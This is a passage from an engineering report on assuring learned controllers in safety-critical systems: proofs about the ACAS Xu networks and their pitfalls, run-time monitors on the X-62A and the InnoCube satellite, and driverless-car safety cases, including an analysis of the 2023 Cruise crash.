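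Christensen and colleagues report that earlier researchers proved closed-loop properties for simplified, open-source versions of these systems. A later comparison found that no existing tool could both settle every case and handle large problems. A closed-loop proof also depends on the assumptions in $f$ about how the intruder flies and how quickly the aircraft responds. Assuming an unrealistic response time would invalidate the proof, much as assuming a four-second pilot reaction undermined Boeing's assessment of MCAS.

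### How rounding can break a proof

Most proofs treat the network as a formula with exact numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. In 32-bit arithmetic,

$$(100{,}000{,}000+1)-100{,}000{,}000=0,$$

because the format has no room for the extra 1 next to such a large number. If the computer subtracts first and adds the 1 afterwards, the result is 1. Two processors that add up the inputs of a neuron in a different order can therefore calculate slightly different scores, and when two advisories are almost tied, they can choose different ones.

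Verifiers also round numbers. Katz and colleagues did so because exact fractions would have been too slow. Their program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded one in a million. They acknowledged that these checks increase confidence in the answer but don't guarantee that it is correct.

The organisers of VNN-COMP changed their rules for this reason. In earlier years, they accepted counterexamples that slightly missed the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could report a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly within the input range. If its output misses the limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against a tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that borderline cases can still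 depend on the software that runs the network.

Engineers can protect a proof against rounding errors by adding a margin. They prove that some turn's score is better than COC's by at least $m$. If rounding can change the difference between the two scores by at most $e$, and $e<m$, the turn still has the better score on the real computer. Engineers need a reliable value for $e$ on the aircraft's hardware, and the stricter property is harder to prove.

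### A proof for the wrong distances

A verifier proves exactly the formula it receives, so if the formula uses the wrong unit, the proof can be correct but useless. In an example with invented numbers, a network expects the distance to the intruder in feet, divided by 56,000 so that the input lies between 0 and 1. The safety requirement forbids the network from advising "clear of conflict" (COC) when an intruder is directly ahead, 600 to 1,800 metres away.

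The engineer who writes the property overlooks the unit and divides the metres by 56,000:

| | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Range in the proof | 600 / 56,000 = 0.011 | 1,800 / 56,000 = 0.032 |
| Range in the requirement | 1,969 feet / 56,000 = 0.035 | 5,906 feet / 56,000 = 0.105 |

The verifier correctly reports that the property holds, but it checked distances of 600 to 1,800 feet, which include none of the distances in the requirement. For example, an intruder 1,000 metres ahead gives an input of 0.059, for which the network might advise COC.

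As with Mars Climate Orbiter, a test with a known answer can expose this mistake. An engineer places a simulated intruder 1,000 metres ahead, passes the sensor data through the real software, and records the number that reaches the network. If that number lies outside the range in the proof, the proof does not cover this situation.

The meaning of the outputs can cause the same problem. The networks that Katz and colleagues verified select the advisory with the lowest score, but those of Christensen and colleagues select the one with the highest. If someone copied the property "COC never has the lowest score" from the first project to the second, a verifier might prove it, but the proof would only show that COC is never the worst advisory, and the network could still select it every time.

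Christensen and colleagues publish a file with their networks that states the unit and range of each input, which makes this kind of error less likely. But their paper gives the same angles in degrees in one table and in radians in another.

### A network with a table of its errors

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) took a different approach. The original table is finite, so they ran the network on every entry and stored the ones it got wrong in a smaller table. In operation, the program first looks up the current situation in this error table. It uses the stored advisory if there is one and otherwise runs the network. They call the combination a Safety Net, after earlier work on the same idea.

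They built one for each of two simplified, open-source systems. HCAS advises turns and VCAS advises climbs and descents.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points that the network gets right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the error table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

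The percentages work out to about 7,500 errors among 2.2 million points for HCAS and about 810,000 among 36 million for VCAS. The VCAS error table therefore takes up almost all of that system's memory, although a more compact format could reduce the total to an estimated 20 MiB (a MiB is 1,048,576 bytes). Both systems already fit into 512 megabytes, and finding an advisory took less than a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop computer.

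The developers trained the networks on every grid point and kept no data back for testing. This is acceptable here because the networks are meant to memorise the grid points. Any remaining errors go into the table, so a worse network only makes the table larger. Testing on no new data would normally be a serious mistake, because a network can memorise its training data and fail on anything new.

The researchers describe the result as 100% correct, but this applies only to the grid points. A real intruder is almost never exactly at a grid point, so the program moves each situation to the closest one. The original tables instead interpolated, blending the scores of neighbouring points. HCAS has a grid point every 9 degrees of direction, so an intruder up to 4.5 degrees off the nose can count as directly ahead. At 9,000 feet, that is an error of up to 700 feet to the side. The paper's claim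 that complete training and testing ensures "accurate outputs across real-world applications" therefore goes further than the evidence.

An earlier Safety Net avoided this gap by dividing the possible situations into 304,000 small boxes with no space between them. Its developers tried to prove that the network agreed with the table everywhere in each box, and they added the boxes without a proof to the error table. But this version covered only one speed for each aircraft and one value for the time until the aircraft are too close in height. Its networks also took up at least 122 megabytes.

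HCAS and VCAS are also much simpler than the real systems. HCAS assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, while the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds from zero to about 1,000. The researchers estimate that a comparable grid for the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points in each part, over 20,000 times as many as in their own grid. They present the sizes they report as a demonstration of the method, not an estimate for a certified product.

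"Correct" means that the system gives the same advisory as the table. If the table contains a bad advisory, the Safety Net reproduces it.

### EASA's guidance for learned software

The existing standard for aviation software works for some low-criticality learned systems, such as the runway sign classifier, but a wrong advisory from a collision avoidance system can be catastrophic. EASA, the European regulator, is developing additional guidance centered on learning assurance, which extends the development assurance already used for conventional aviation software. Learning assurance is planned and documented work to show that the data, the training and the finished network are right for the intended use.

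Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. Requirements lead down the left side to the code, and tests lead up the right side to the finished system. EASA's W-shaped process adds a second V in the middle for the learned part. In simplified form, the steps are:

1. Write the requirements for the learned part and define its operating domain, the conditions in which it may be used.
2. Collect and check the data.
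3. Train the network.
4. Verify the trained network against its requirements.
5. Convert it into the form that will run on the aircraft.
6. Verify that form separately, then test it as part of the whole system.

Steps 4 and 6 are separate checks because the conversion can change the rounding or the scale of an input. A proof about the network on the developer's workstation therefore does not automatically apply to the version on board.

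The current guidance, Issue 02 from 2024, also requires developers to state how well the network will perform on inputs outside its training data. EASA acknowledges that theoretical bounds on the error for such inputs are usually too loose for large networks. Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net does not have this error because they checked every possible input. This is true on the grid, but an applicant would still have to justify rounding every real situation to the nearest grid point.

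In June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance from machine learning to artificial intelligence in general. It splits the requirement on unseen inputs into an estimate before testing and a check afterwards. The proposal was still open for comment when Christensen and colleagues wrote their paper, so its details could change.

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are also writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described it as forthcoming, under its earlier number, AS6983. Researchers have already applied the working group's approach in a safety case for an ACAS Xu network with an error table. They argue mainly that the original table is the specification, so checking the system against the whole table is a complete test of the requirements.

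The planned standard leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. The ACAS Xu networks learned from a table that already contained a score for each advisory. There is usually no such table for a flight controller trained by trial and error in a simulator, so engineers cannot list its mistakes by comparing its outputs with the right answers.

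## Learned flight controllers with a verified monitor

Even without a table of right answers, engineers can let a learned controller fly under a run-time monitor, a program simple enough to verify by ordinary means, which hands control to a safe backup when a limit is near. The US Air Force relied on protection of this kind in 2022 and 2023, when learned agents flew a fighter aircraft through air-combat manoeuvres. (An agent here is a program that chooses manoeuvres using a trained neural network.)

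### Learned agents in a fighter aircraft

The aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, is a modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School in California uses to test flight control software. Many of the agents came from Air Combat Evolution, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The school's commandant, quoted by DefenseScoop (2024), said they controlled the aircraft's flight path. According to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), an outside program does this by receiving the X-62A's state and sending back commands such as a roll rate and a load factor (how many g the aircraft should pull). The aircraft's own software then works out how to move the control surfaces.

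Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024) quotes the programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, as saying that the agents learned in "billions" of simulated runs. In August 2020, the winner of a DARPA contest beat an experienced F-16 pilot who was flying a simulator. Hefron also said that the simulations in which agents had beaten humans had no rules against exceeding the F-16's structural limits. The team added those rules shortly before the real flights, so the early victories are weak evidence of how well an agent could fight in a real aircraft, which must stay within those limits.

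The X-62A made 12 flights with learned agents between 1 and 16 December 2022. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*, DARPA's agents fought simulated opponents at close range, while agents from the Air Force Research Laboratory fought them from beyond visual range. Engineers could swap agents in minutes, and update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) mentions some differences from the simulations but no major problems. The programme had skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more.

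In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose encounters, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds.

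The DARPA programme's team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. In one four-week period, it changed over 30,000 lines and adjusted up to 8 million network parameters per agent, according to The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024).

At this pace, the flights are weak evidence about any one agent. By the $3/p$ rule, 21 flights without a failure support a failure rate below about one in seven flights, and only if the same program flew every time. Any change to the program restarts the count. Safety therefore had to come from something that did not change between flights.

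### Safety trips and safety pilots

The aircraft already had an older protection system, which engineers had proven in flight in the late 1990s. According to The Air Current, its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The team left the trips unchanged when it installed the agents. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said the trips kept every test no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

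The team also kept the agents out of situations that would be hard to recover from. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the companies that built the agents, mentions a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet among the criteria for breaking off a fight.

Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off an agent during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but Kohler doesn't report how often the automatic system tripped, so the result does not show how often an agent came close to a limit. A pilot would also be a poor substitute for the automatic system at close range. Boeing allowed pilots four seconds to react to MCAS, but the aircraft in the dogfights covered the last 2,000 feet in less than a third of that time.

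### Controller, monitor, backup and switch

The general form of this design is called the Simplex architecture. The computer scientist Lui Sha set it out in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It has four parts:

- a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify
- a backup controller, which performs less well but is simple enough to verify
- a monitor, which checks whether the backup could still keep the vehicle safe
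- a switch, which gives control to the backup when the monitor demands it

ASTM F3269, a standard practice that ASTM International first published in 2017, applies the same idea to aircraft under the name run-time assurance. The main advantage is that the proof assumes nothing about what the complex controller will command. Engineers can therefore replace the controller's network without repeating the proof, as long as the other three parts and the vehicle stay the same.

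The proof has to establish three things:

1. The monitor sees the true state of the vehicle, to within a known error.
2. It switches in time.
3. The backup is safe from every state in which it can take over.

The second and third can be combined into one switching condition. Let $S$ be the set of all states from which the backup can keep the vehicle within its limits for good. Let $\Delta$ be the longest time between a measurement and the moment when a switch based on the next measurement takes effect. The monitor may leave the complex controller in charge only if

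$$\mathrm{Reach}(\hat{x},\Delta)\subseteq S.$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the measured state, and $\mathrm{Reach}(\hat{x},\Delta)$ contains every state the vehicle could be in after time $\Delta$, whatever the controller commands and allowing for measurement error. If any of these states lies outside $S$, the monitor has to switch now.

### A braking example

Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The backup brakes at 5 m/s², and half a second passes before the brakes take effect. The car needs

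$$d=v\,\Delta+\frac{v^2}{2a}=20\times0.5+\frac{20^2}{2\times5}=10+40=50\ \text{m}.$$

The monitor must therefore act when the obstacle is 50 metres away.

This figure assumes the car holds its speed during the half second. But the controller still controls the car then, and the proof is supposed to hold whatever the controller does. If the controller accelerates at 3 m/s², the car travels slightly further before braking and brakes from 21.5 m/s. The road may also be wet, or the sensor may overestimate the distance.

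| What the monitor allows for | Distance at which it must act |
|---|---|
| constant speed during the delay, dry road | 50 m |
| a distance reading up to 2 m too long | 52 m |
| acceleration of 3 m/s² during the delay | 57 m |
| a wet road, with braking at 3 m/s² | 77 m |
| all three of these together | 89 m |

Now suppose the monitor uses the simple 50-metre rule, but the distance arrives in feet and the monitor reads it as metres. At 50 metres, the sensor sends 164, and the monitor does nothing. It acts when the number falls to 50, which is 50 feet, or about 15 metres. The car uses up 10 of those metres before the brakes take effect and hits the obstacle at

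$$\sqrt{20^2-2\times5\times5.2}\approx18.6\ \text{m/s}.$$

The proof of the 50-metre rule is still correct, but the first of the three conditions is false. A monitor therefore needs the same interface specification, unit checks and end-to-end tests as any other control software. It needs them more than the learned controller does, because the monitor is there to catch the controller's errors.

### A turn instead of a brake

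An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its backup has to be a manoeuvre. Singletary and colleagues built a system called Guardrails for the X-62A and tested it in September 2024. Its backup is a level turn of up to 180 degrees, which takes the aircraft away from forbidden airspace without losing height.

In a level turn with a bank angle $\phi$ at speed $V$, the load factor $n$ and turning radius $R$ are

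$$n=\frac{1}{\cos\phi},\qquad R=\frac{V^2}{g\tan\phi}.$$

In one test, the limit was 4 g and the aircraft banked to about 75 degrees. A level turn at that angle takes 3.9 g, so the aircraft could not have turned much more tightly. At an assumed speed of 200 m/s, the radius is about 1,100 metres. If the aircraft takes two seconds to roll into the turn, it covers another 400 metres. An aircraft flying straight at the boundary would therefore have to begin its turn about 1.5 kilometres away.

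Guardrails doesn't store such distances. It repeatedly simulates the backup turn from the aircraft's current state and records the smallest margin to any limit. With $h$ as the margin to the nearest limit, $x_t$ as the predicted state $t$ seconds into the turn, and $h_b$ as a number that is positive or zero if the turn ends in a safe state, the remaining margin is

$$m=\min\Bigl(\min_{0\le t\le T}h(x_t),\;h_b(x_T)\Bigr).$$

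As long as $m$ is not negative, the backup still works.

Instead of switching abruptly, Guardrails then mixes the two commands:

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{backup}},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,m)}.$$

Far from any limit, $\lambda$ is almost zero and the pilot's command passes through. At the edge of the safe set, $\lambda$ is 1 and the backup has full control. The constant $\beta$ determines how close to a limit the aircraft gets before the backup has much influence.

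Over five flights and 14 tests, a human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed within the set altitudes and outside the forbidden airspace. It exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g, because Guardrails capped only the commanded load factor and the aircraft briefly overshot the command, which the model did not predict. The model treats the aircraft as a point and leaves out wind. Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the model. They present Guardrails as suitable for learned agents too, but these flights tested it only with a human pilot.

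### A learned controller in orbit

InnoCube is a 4.2-kilogram German research satellite launched in January 2025. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports that a neural network turned it to a commanded orientation on 30 October 2025, and describes this as the first success of its kind in orbit. Once a second, the network takes in 39 numbers, including the satellite's turning rates and the speeds of its three reaction wheels, and commands a torque for each wheel.

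The team trained the network entirely in simulation, randomly varying the simulated satellite's properties, such as how strongly it resists being turned, so that the network would not depend on exact values. The real satellite still behaved in ways the simulation had left out. After it was switched on, a wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds, and its measured speed sometimes jumped by more than 150 revolutions per minute (rpm) although its real speed had not changed.

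In a test of seven consecutive manoeuvres, the network brought the satellite to within 1 degree of its target every time. Each manoeuvre took 44 to 96 seconds, while the simulation had predicted 14 to 38. The satellite's conventional controller achieved this precision in only three of seven manoeuvres, but its designers had not tuned it for high precision, so the comparison is weak evidence about conventional controllers in general.

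A monitor called the Safety Cage ran alongside the network. The main limits were a turning rate of 20 degrees per second about any axis, wheel speeds of 1,500 rpm for two wheels and 700 rpm for the third, and 15 minutes per experiment. If the satellite exceeded a limit, the Safety Cage would turn off the network and send no further commands to the wheels, which would lose power some time later. Doing nothing is a safe backup for InnoCube because it has solar panels on all its long sides and collects enough energy even while tumbling. It would not be a safe backup for an aircraft.

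Even this backup has a condition. A spinning wheel stores angular momentum, and when the wheel stops, the satellite takes it over. Djebko and colleagues list this among the critical failures they considered, and their figures allow an estimate for the third wheel. At 700 rpm (73.3 radians per second), with $I_w$ and $I_s$ as the moments of inertia of the wheel and the satellite, a satellite that was at rest would end up turning at

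$$\omega=\frac{I_w\,\Omega}{I_s}=\frac{5.68\times10^{-5}\times73.3}{0.00985}\approx0.42\ \text{rad/s}\approx24^\circ\text{ per second}.$$

This is slightly above the project's limit of 20. The result would have been 17 with the original wheel limit of 500 rpm, which the team later relaxed. The satellite may well tolerate 24 degrees per second, but the third condition requires someone to check this before raising the limit.

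The Safety Cage never intervened in the experiments, partly because the team trained the network further after introducing the turning-rate limit, with penalties for exceeding 10 degrees per second. This is a good sign for the network, but it means the experiments did not test the fallback. Engineers could test it by uploading a deliberately bad controller or setting a limit so low that a normal manoeuvre exceeds it.

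### Real sensors on the X-62A

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, noted that the X-62A had not yet flown its agents with real-world sensors or against uncooperative opponents. The first gap narrowed in April 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* reports that an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights. Lockheed Martin (2026), whose sensor the aircraft carried, calls the intercepts successful. Even if the agent never failed, 27 successes only support a failure rate below about 11% per intercept.

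A separate series of flights that month tested stricter safety constraints to keep an agent within limits set by its operators. Earlier in the year, Lockheed Martin had announced flights in which an agent practised evading missiles. Test pilots were on board to disconnect it (The Aviationist, 2026).

Live sensors make the monitor's task harder as well as the agent's. An aircraft can measure its own altitude and g-load well, but checking a rule about the distance to another aircraft depends on how well the sensors locate it. A passive infrared sensor measures direction much more directly than distance. A monitor that relied on one would need a large margin for error or a second sensor, such as radar.

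### Tasks without a safe backup

The design fails if no safe backup exists. A lander a few metres above Mars cannot stop and wait for instructions, and an aircraft in a steep dive near the ground may already be too low to recover.

Engineers can often avoid this by restricting the task. The 10,000-foot minimum on the X-62A gave the safety pilots room to recover. For a lander, the backup could be a simpler program that completes the landing with less precision or more fuel. But engineers then have to build and verify that backup for the whole landing, and the learned controller has to improve on it enough to justify the extra work. If nobody can build a simple controller that lands safely, the monitor has no safe backup to switch to.

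The X-62A flights solve only part of this problem, because their backup ultimately relied on a human pilot. An uncrewed aircraft would have to recover and keep flying by itself. The turn that Guardrails uses could do some of this, but it does not account for other aircraft. Singletary and colleagues leave collision avoidance to future work. It would need a different backup manoeuvre, because an aircraft making a level turn in a dogfight at 2,000 feet could turn into its opponent.

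### Shared sensors and computers

A monitor that reads the same sensor as the controller can fail along with it when the sensor is wrong, much as Ariane 5's identical guidance units shared a fault. On InnoCube, the network and the turning-rate limit both depend on the gyroscope. If the gyroscope wrongly reported no rotation, the network might keep spinning the satellite faster, and the rate limit would never trigger.

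The wheel-speed limit offers some protection here because it depends on a different measurement. The network would have to spin up a wheel to turn the satellite faster, and the Safety Cage would detect the change in wheel speed. This protection requires measuring a second physical quantity that changes when the first one does, but it doesn't require a second gyroscope.

Faulty readings can also trigger an unnecessary switch. In one InnoCube test, the measured speed of the third wheel suddenly jumped by about 185 rpm. If the wheel had been turning at 600 rpm, the reading would have been about 785 rpm, above the limit of 700. Requiring several high readings in a row would filter out brief jumps, but it would also delay the switch, so engineers would have to add the delay to $\Delta$.

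A shared processor can also be a weakness, because the learned controller might use up the monitor's computing time or overwrite its memory. Engineers can prevent this with separate hardware or with an operating system that strictly isolates the two programs, but they have to verify that operating system as well.

### Limits that are too tight

A monitor designed for the worst case in every respect may intervene so often that the learned controller is useless. In the braking example, a monitor that allows for a wet road, sudden acceleration and a sensor error acts at 89 metres, although 50 metres would be enough on a dry road with a steady controller. In traffic, the car might brake for obstacles it would easily have avoided.

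Guardrails had this problem near the altitude floor, where it began to act relatively far from the limit. When the pilot kept pushing towards the floor, the aircraft also bobbed as control shifted back and forth between the pilot and the backup. Giving the backup more control near the limit would reduce the bobbing, but Singletary and colleagues chose not to because it would leave the pilot less freedom there.

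One reply is that a monitor can calculate its margin from the current situation instead of using a fixed worst case. A car that measures the grip of the road could use the 77-metre distance only when the road is wet. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a safety filter supervised a learned network in a simulated X-62A on a collision course. The filter looks for a safe command close to the network's, and the paper claims that this performs better than using a cautious backup directly. The claim is plausible, but it comes from a simulation, and the filter's calculation is harder to verify than a simple switch because it is more complex.

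Needless switching can also make a system less safe. Suppose the learned controller gives a dangerous command $r$ times an hour and the monitor misses a fraction $q$ of these commands. If the monitor switches $s$ times an hour in total and the backup fails in a fraction $b$ of those cases, the rate of accidents is roughly

$$r\,q+s\,b.$$

Suppose the controller issues one dangerous command every 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of them. The first term is then one accident per million hours. If the monitor switches to the backup once every 10 hours, nearly always needlessly, and the backup fails once in 100,000 switches, the second term is just as large. The second term is a real concern, because the A320 that pitched down in October 2025 was probably switching between computers at the time.

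Engineers can measure $s$ and find out how many switches are needless by saving the state of a simulation each time the monitor intervenes, then rerunning it from that point with the monitor off. If the learned controller stays within all limits, the switch was needless. The flight records from Guardrails show when the monitor intervened, but this measurement needs a simulator because a real flight cannot be rerun from the same state. Errors in the simulator, such as InnoCube's missing wheel delays, also affect the result.

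### What regulators still lack

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems (2026)*, an FAA-sponsored report published in June, assesses run-time assurance and other ways to make learned systems acceptable in aircraft. It also covers contingency management, which means planning what the aircraft does after something goes wrong. The report recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with these systems. It concludes that safety-critical use still requires significant advances in safety assurance and certification.

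The project behind the report ran from September 2021 to September 2024, so it ended before InnoCube's network flew and before the X-62A's agents used live infrared data. Those flights add evidence that learned controllers can work outside a simulator. To accept a monitor, a certification authority would still need a documented argument that all three conditions hold for a particular aircraft, with its real sensors, delays and backup. The X-62A could fly without such an argument for each new agent because it was a research aircraft with long-established safety trips and a pilot ready to take over.

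## Evidence for driverless cars before and after release

Unlike the X-62A, a driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, and the people around it have not agreed to take part in a test. Its developer needs enough evidence to justify removing the driver, and must keep collecting evidence afterwards because the software keeps changing. This has proved difficult for two American companies. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has by far the larger driving record, but it has had to recall its software several times for behaviour that it had not found in testing.

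### Scenes that nobody listed

Each ACAS Xu network takes five numbers as input, so a verifier can cover every combination in a stated range. A car's cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) produce millions of values. Someone could describe a street with fewer values, but they would first have to decide which features to include, and even a crude description with 20 features, each with five possible values, gives $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion, scenes.

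An invented example shows why driving more miles doesn't complete the list. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare event, and each turns up on average once in 100 million miles. A fleet then meets one of them about every 10,000 miles. After 100 million miles, the chance that a particular kind has still not appeared is

$$e^{-1}\approx0.37,$$

so about 3,700 kinds remain unseen, and more than a third of the rare events the fleet meets next will be new to it.

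Developers combine several methods. In scenario simulation, they take a recorded or invented scene, vary the speeds, distances and timing, and run the driving software through thousands of versions. This is cheap and hurts nobody, but simulated pedestrians only do what their programmers imagined. On a closed course, developers test the real car and its sensors with dummies and staged traffic. The physics is right, but developers have time to test only a few scenes.

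Supervised driving on public roads tests the car in situations that engineers didn't invent. A trained driver takes over when something looks dangerous, so engineers have to simulate what the car would have done next. Staged release then removes the driver in a small operating domain, such as slow streets in one district, and expands that domain step by step. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes Waymo expanding this way, with closed-course trials followed by phased testing on public roads. Waymo now operates in 15 US cities.

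### A fragment of a safety case

None of these methods produces a proof, so somebody has to argue that together they are enough. A safety case is that argument in writing, with the evidence attached. This invented fragment covers what a car does after a crash:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | After a collision, the car does not move while a person may be underneath it. |
| Argument | The software detects the collision, works out where the person is, and keeps the car stationary if the person was in front. |
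| Evidence | The car stayed where it was in 10,000 simulated frontal collisions and 50 on a closed course with a dummy. |
| Doubt | Every dummy was standing upright. The simulator gave the software each person's exact position. |

Without the last row, a reader would see only 10,050 passes. Including it means the developer has to respond, and there are several ways to do so. The developer can test with dummies lying on the road, make the simulated sensors as imperfect as the real ones, or change the design so that less has to be proved. For example, the car could stay still after any contact until a human operator has looked at the camera images.

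UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, requires a safety case of this kind. The standard covers the whole life of the product, including maintenance, software updates and the people who assist the cars remotely. It lists many hazards and situations that the developer must address or give a reason for leaving out. The developer must also define measurements that would reveal a false claim once the cars are on the road, and someone independent of the developers must assess the case. The standard sets no driving test or minimum mileage. This is sensible, since a fixed test would soon be out of date, but it makes the result depend heavily on how hard the assessor looks for reasons to doubt the case. No US federal rule requires companies to follow the standard.

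### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossed a San Francisco street against the pedestrian signal. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash, and released the report with many passages blacked out (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merged the report's timelines into one. The times below are measured from when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

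| Seconds | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph, rising |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her, and she stops in the Nissan's lane | rising |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time | about 19 mph |
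| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car starts to move again | up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good after about 20 feet | 0 |

The driverless car tracked the pedestrian without difficulty until a Nissan hit her. After that, the software recognised her only intermittently. The car braked because it detected something unidentified in the road ahead.

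Exponent calculated that braking would have prevented the car from hitting the pedestrian only if the command had come at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was when she landed. No system can react instantly, and Exponent estimated that a human driver would have needed 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. But the Nissan had hit her two seconds earlier, in full view of the car's cameras. The software checked the predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian against the car's own path, but not against each other. Koopman, who led the writing of UL 4600, argues that the software should have treated a collision one lane away as a danger. According to Exponent's summary, reacting to that collision might still not have prevented the second one. This seems inconsistent with Exponent's own figures, because a car at 18 mph can brake to a stop in well under two seconds.

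### Why the car moved again

After a collision, the software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over out of traffic, depending partly on where the impact had been. It determined this from the object's last tracked position before contact. The woman was lying so close to the bumper that the car's body hid all of her from the lidar except one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, which called for the milder response of pulling over to stop in the outermost lane.

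The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there. However, its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software treated the position as unacceptable and drove on. In simplified form, the logic had these outcomes:

| Recorded impact | Lane edge on the map | Response |
|---|---|---|
| front | correct or wrong | the car stays where it is |
| side | correct | the car is already in the outermost lane and stays there |
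| side | wrong | the car pulls over |

Exponent attributes the second movement to the wrong position rather than to the failure to recognise a pedestrian, because the collision logic treated every object other than a vehicle as a person. Cameras on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. The movement ended because her body's resistance made one wheel turn at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Otherwise, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

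Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash. As with MCAS, the software met its specification, and the error was in the specification. Koopman mainly criticizes the decision to let a car move by itself after hitting something that might be a person. The car waited a twentieth of a second. Human operators connected to it within five seconds, but by then it was already dragging the woman. One plausible motive for the decision is that Cruise was under pressure to clear the road quickly, because its stranded cars had blocked traffic before.

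### The test that would have shown it

A closed-course test with a dummy lying low in front of the car could have exposed the error, but the result would have depended on the lane. In the outermost lane, with a correct map, the car would have recorded a side impact, stayed where it was and passed. In an inner lane, it would have pulled over with the dummy underneath, whether or not the map was correct. The test also has to continue after the car first stops, just as a test of Mars Polar Lander's legs had to continue until the landing.

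A simulation could have shown the same thing, but only if it reproduced the blind area near the bumper. A simulator that gave the software the pedestrian's exact position would have hidden the error, much as the assumed 15-millisecond warning did for Schiaparelli. Testers could also have used fault injection, replacing the true impact position with a wrong one and combining this with a wrong lane edge. In the outermost lane, the software would have passed a test with either fault alone.

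Koopman recounts that some Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence was unlikely, but the dangerous part was a person low on the ground in front of the car, and people also end up there when they trip, faint or fall off a bicycle.

The recall report that Cruise filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describes the defect in those broader terms. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving data and running extensive simulations to find out when the error could recur. It then recalled the software in 950 cars. The company stated that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. Any correction should achieve at least that, and the report gives no results for similar collisions.

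California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, accusing the company of not disclosing the second movement. More than 100 employees had known of the dragging before Cruise met the regulators on 3 October. Cruise's staff said they had tried to play the full video, but the law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate concluded that connection problems had probably kept the DMV and others from seeing it properly, and that nobody had explained it aloud. Smith (2024), a law professor, noted that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about those at General Motors. Exponent also worked from data and documents that Cruise supplied, and it lacked the time to evaluate the whole design.

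### Waymo and the school buses

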